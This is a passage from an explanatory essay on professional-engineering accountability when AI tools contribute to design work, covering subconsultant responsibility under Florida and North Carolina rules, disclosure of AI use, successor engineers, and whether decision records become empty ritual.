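A subconsultant is a specialist the engineering firm hires for part of the work, such as a study of the soil under a bridge. Who owns that work depends on how the firm uses it. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer* says that an engineer who relies on another's soil report in the normal course of a project has not adopted it as their own. The specialist who sealed the report is still responsible for its conclusions. But if the subconsultant drafts calculations for the firm's engineer to seal, that engineer owns them.

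Undisclosed AI use causes the most trouble when an engineer takes responsible charge of a subcontractor's work. Tripp explains that North Carolina requires these engineers to keep records showing how they did so. An engineer who doesn't know that a language model wrote the calculations can't have controlled the data it received. The checker may even use the same model without realising that the check is no longer independent.

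The firm could also breach its contract with a client. A couple of participants in the ACEC study reported that some infrastructure owners now include terms on AI disclosure, approval and acceptable use. Other clients are relaxed about AI, and one public owner said, "I care whether the answer is right."

Florida Administrative Code's *Request for and Review of Delegated Engineering Documents* (1993) requires an engineer of record who delegates design work to state the engineering requirements in writing and review the documents that come back. As part of this procedure, a firm can also require the subconsultant to identify, with each delivery, any AI tools used, their versions, the parts they contributed to and who checked those parts. If the subconsultant signs this disclosure, a false statement can be traced to the person who signed it. The engineer still has to check the calculations,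 since people make mistakes without AI too.

### When the owner leaves

If Reyes resigns, her open decisions need new owners before her last day. An engineer who takes over unfinished work must meet all of North Carolina's requirements for responsible charge, so signing based on Reyes's notes alone isn't enough.

Florida's procedure for reusing sealed plans is more detailed. The successor must notify the original engineer by certified letter or another verifiable method, and replace the old title block, signature and seal. They don't have to redraw the plans, but they must be able to produce documents showing that they rethought and reworked the entire design process. This can be harder if the vendor has withdrawn the version of the AI tool Reyes used, because the successor can't rerun it and must reach the result another way.

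For the 10-metre stopping distance, Ji wants the record to include where the figure came from, whether it is a target or a verified value, and who is working on each open question. Engineers usually have this information when they write the requirement, but it stays in meeting minutes and analysis notes. Bridge records need the same information, because a successor who reads "no repair" needs to know whether Reyes had the test result or was still waiting for it.

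Resigning doesn't end Reyes's accountability for the decisions she has signed. But someone still at the firm has to receive any evidence that would reopen them, so her record on finding 217 names a post, rather than Reyes personally, as the recipient.

### Whether records become a ritual

Engineers could fill in all these fields without thinking. The Nimrod project team signed off reports that it had not read carefully, and a longer form might only have given it more to sign. Engineers are more likely to write meaningless entries when they are short of time. Fifteen minutes of writing adds little to a four-hour review but more than doubles the length of a ten-minute one, so overloaded engineers will probably paste in the reason they gave last time.

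A firm can make empty entries easier to spot by asking for evidence that only a real check produces, such as a photograph of the bare steel. It also helps if the engineer writes down what would reopen the decision, because that requires thinking about how it could be wrong. Each quarter, an engineer from another office could take five records and try to reach the same decisions from the attached evidence. If 30 of the 40 main-girder records contain an identical sentence, the cause may well be too little time for checking, which is the director's responsibility.

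Evidence that naming an owner changes behaviour is indirect. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, accountability reduced automation errors. This supports naming an owner who expects to be asked whether the decision was right. It gives weaker support for paperwork, because an engineer may complete a record that nobody asks about.

Discipline figures are less encouraging. According to the 2026 training slides from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 28 of the people and firms facing cases in fiscal year 2025 had 42 earlier disciplinary actions between them. Being answerable to the board had evidently not kept them from facing another case, although a new case doesn't prove new misconduct. The figures also leave out people who became more careful after being disciplined and didn't face another case.

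A randomised trial would be more informative. Several firms could introduce named owners and decision records in a random half of their offices, and plant the same kinds of error in AI drafts in every office. If the change raised the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 70%, the trial would need about 350 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A consultancy with 400 findings a year couldn't plant that many without disrupting its ordinary work, but a regulator could organise a trial across dozens of firms.
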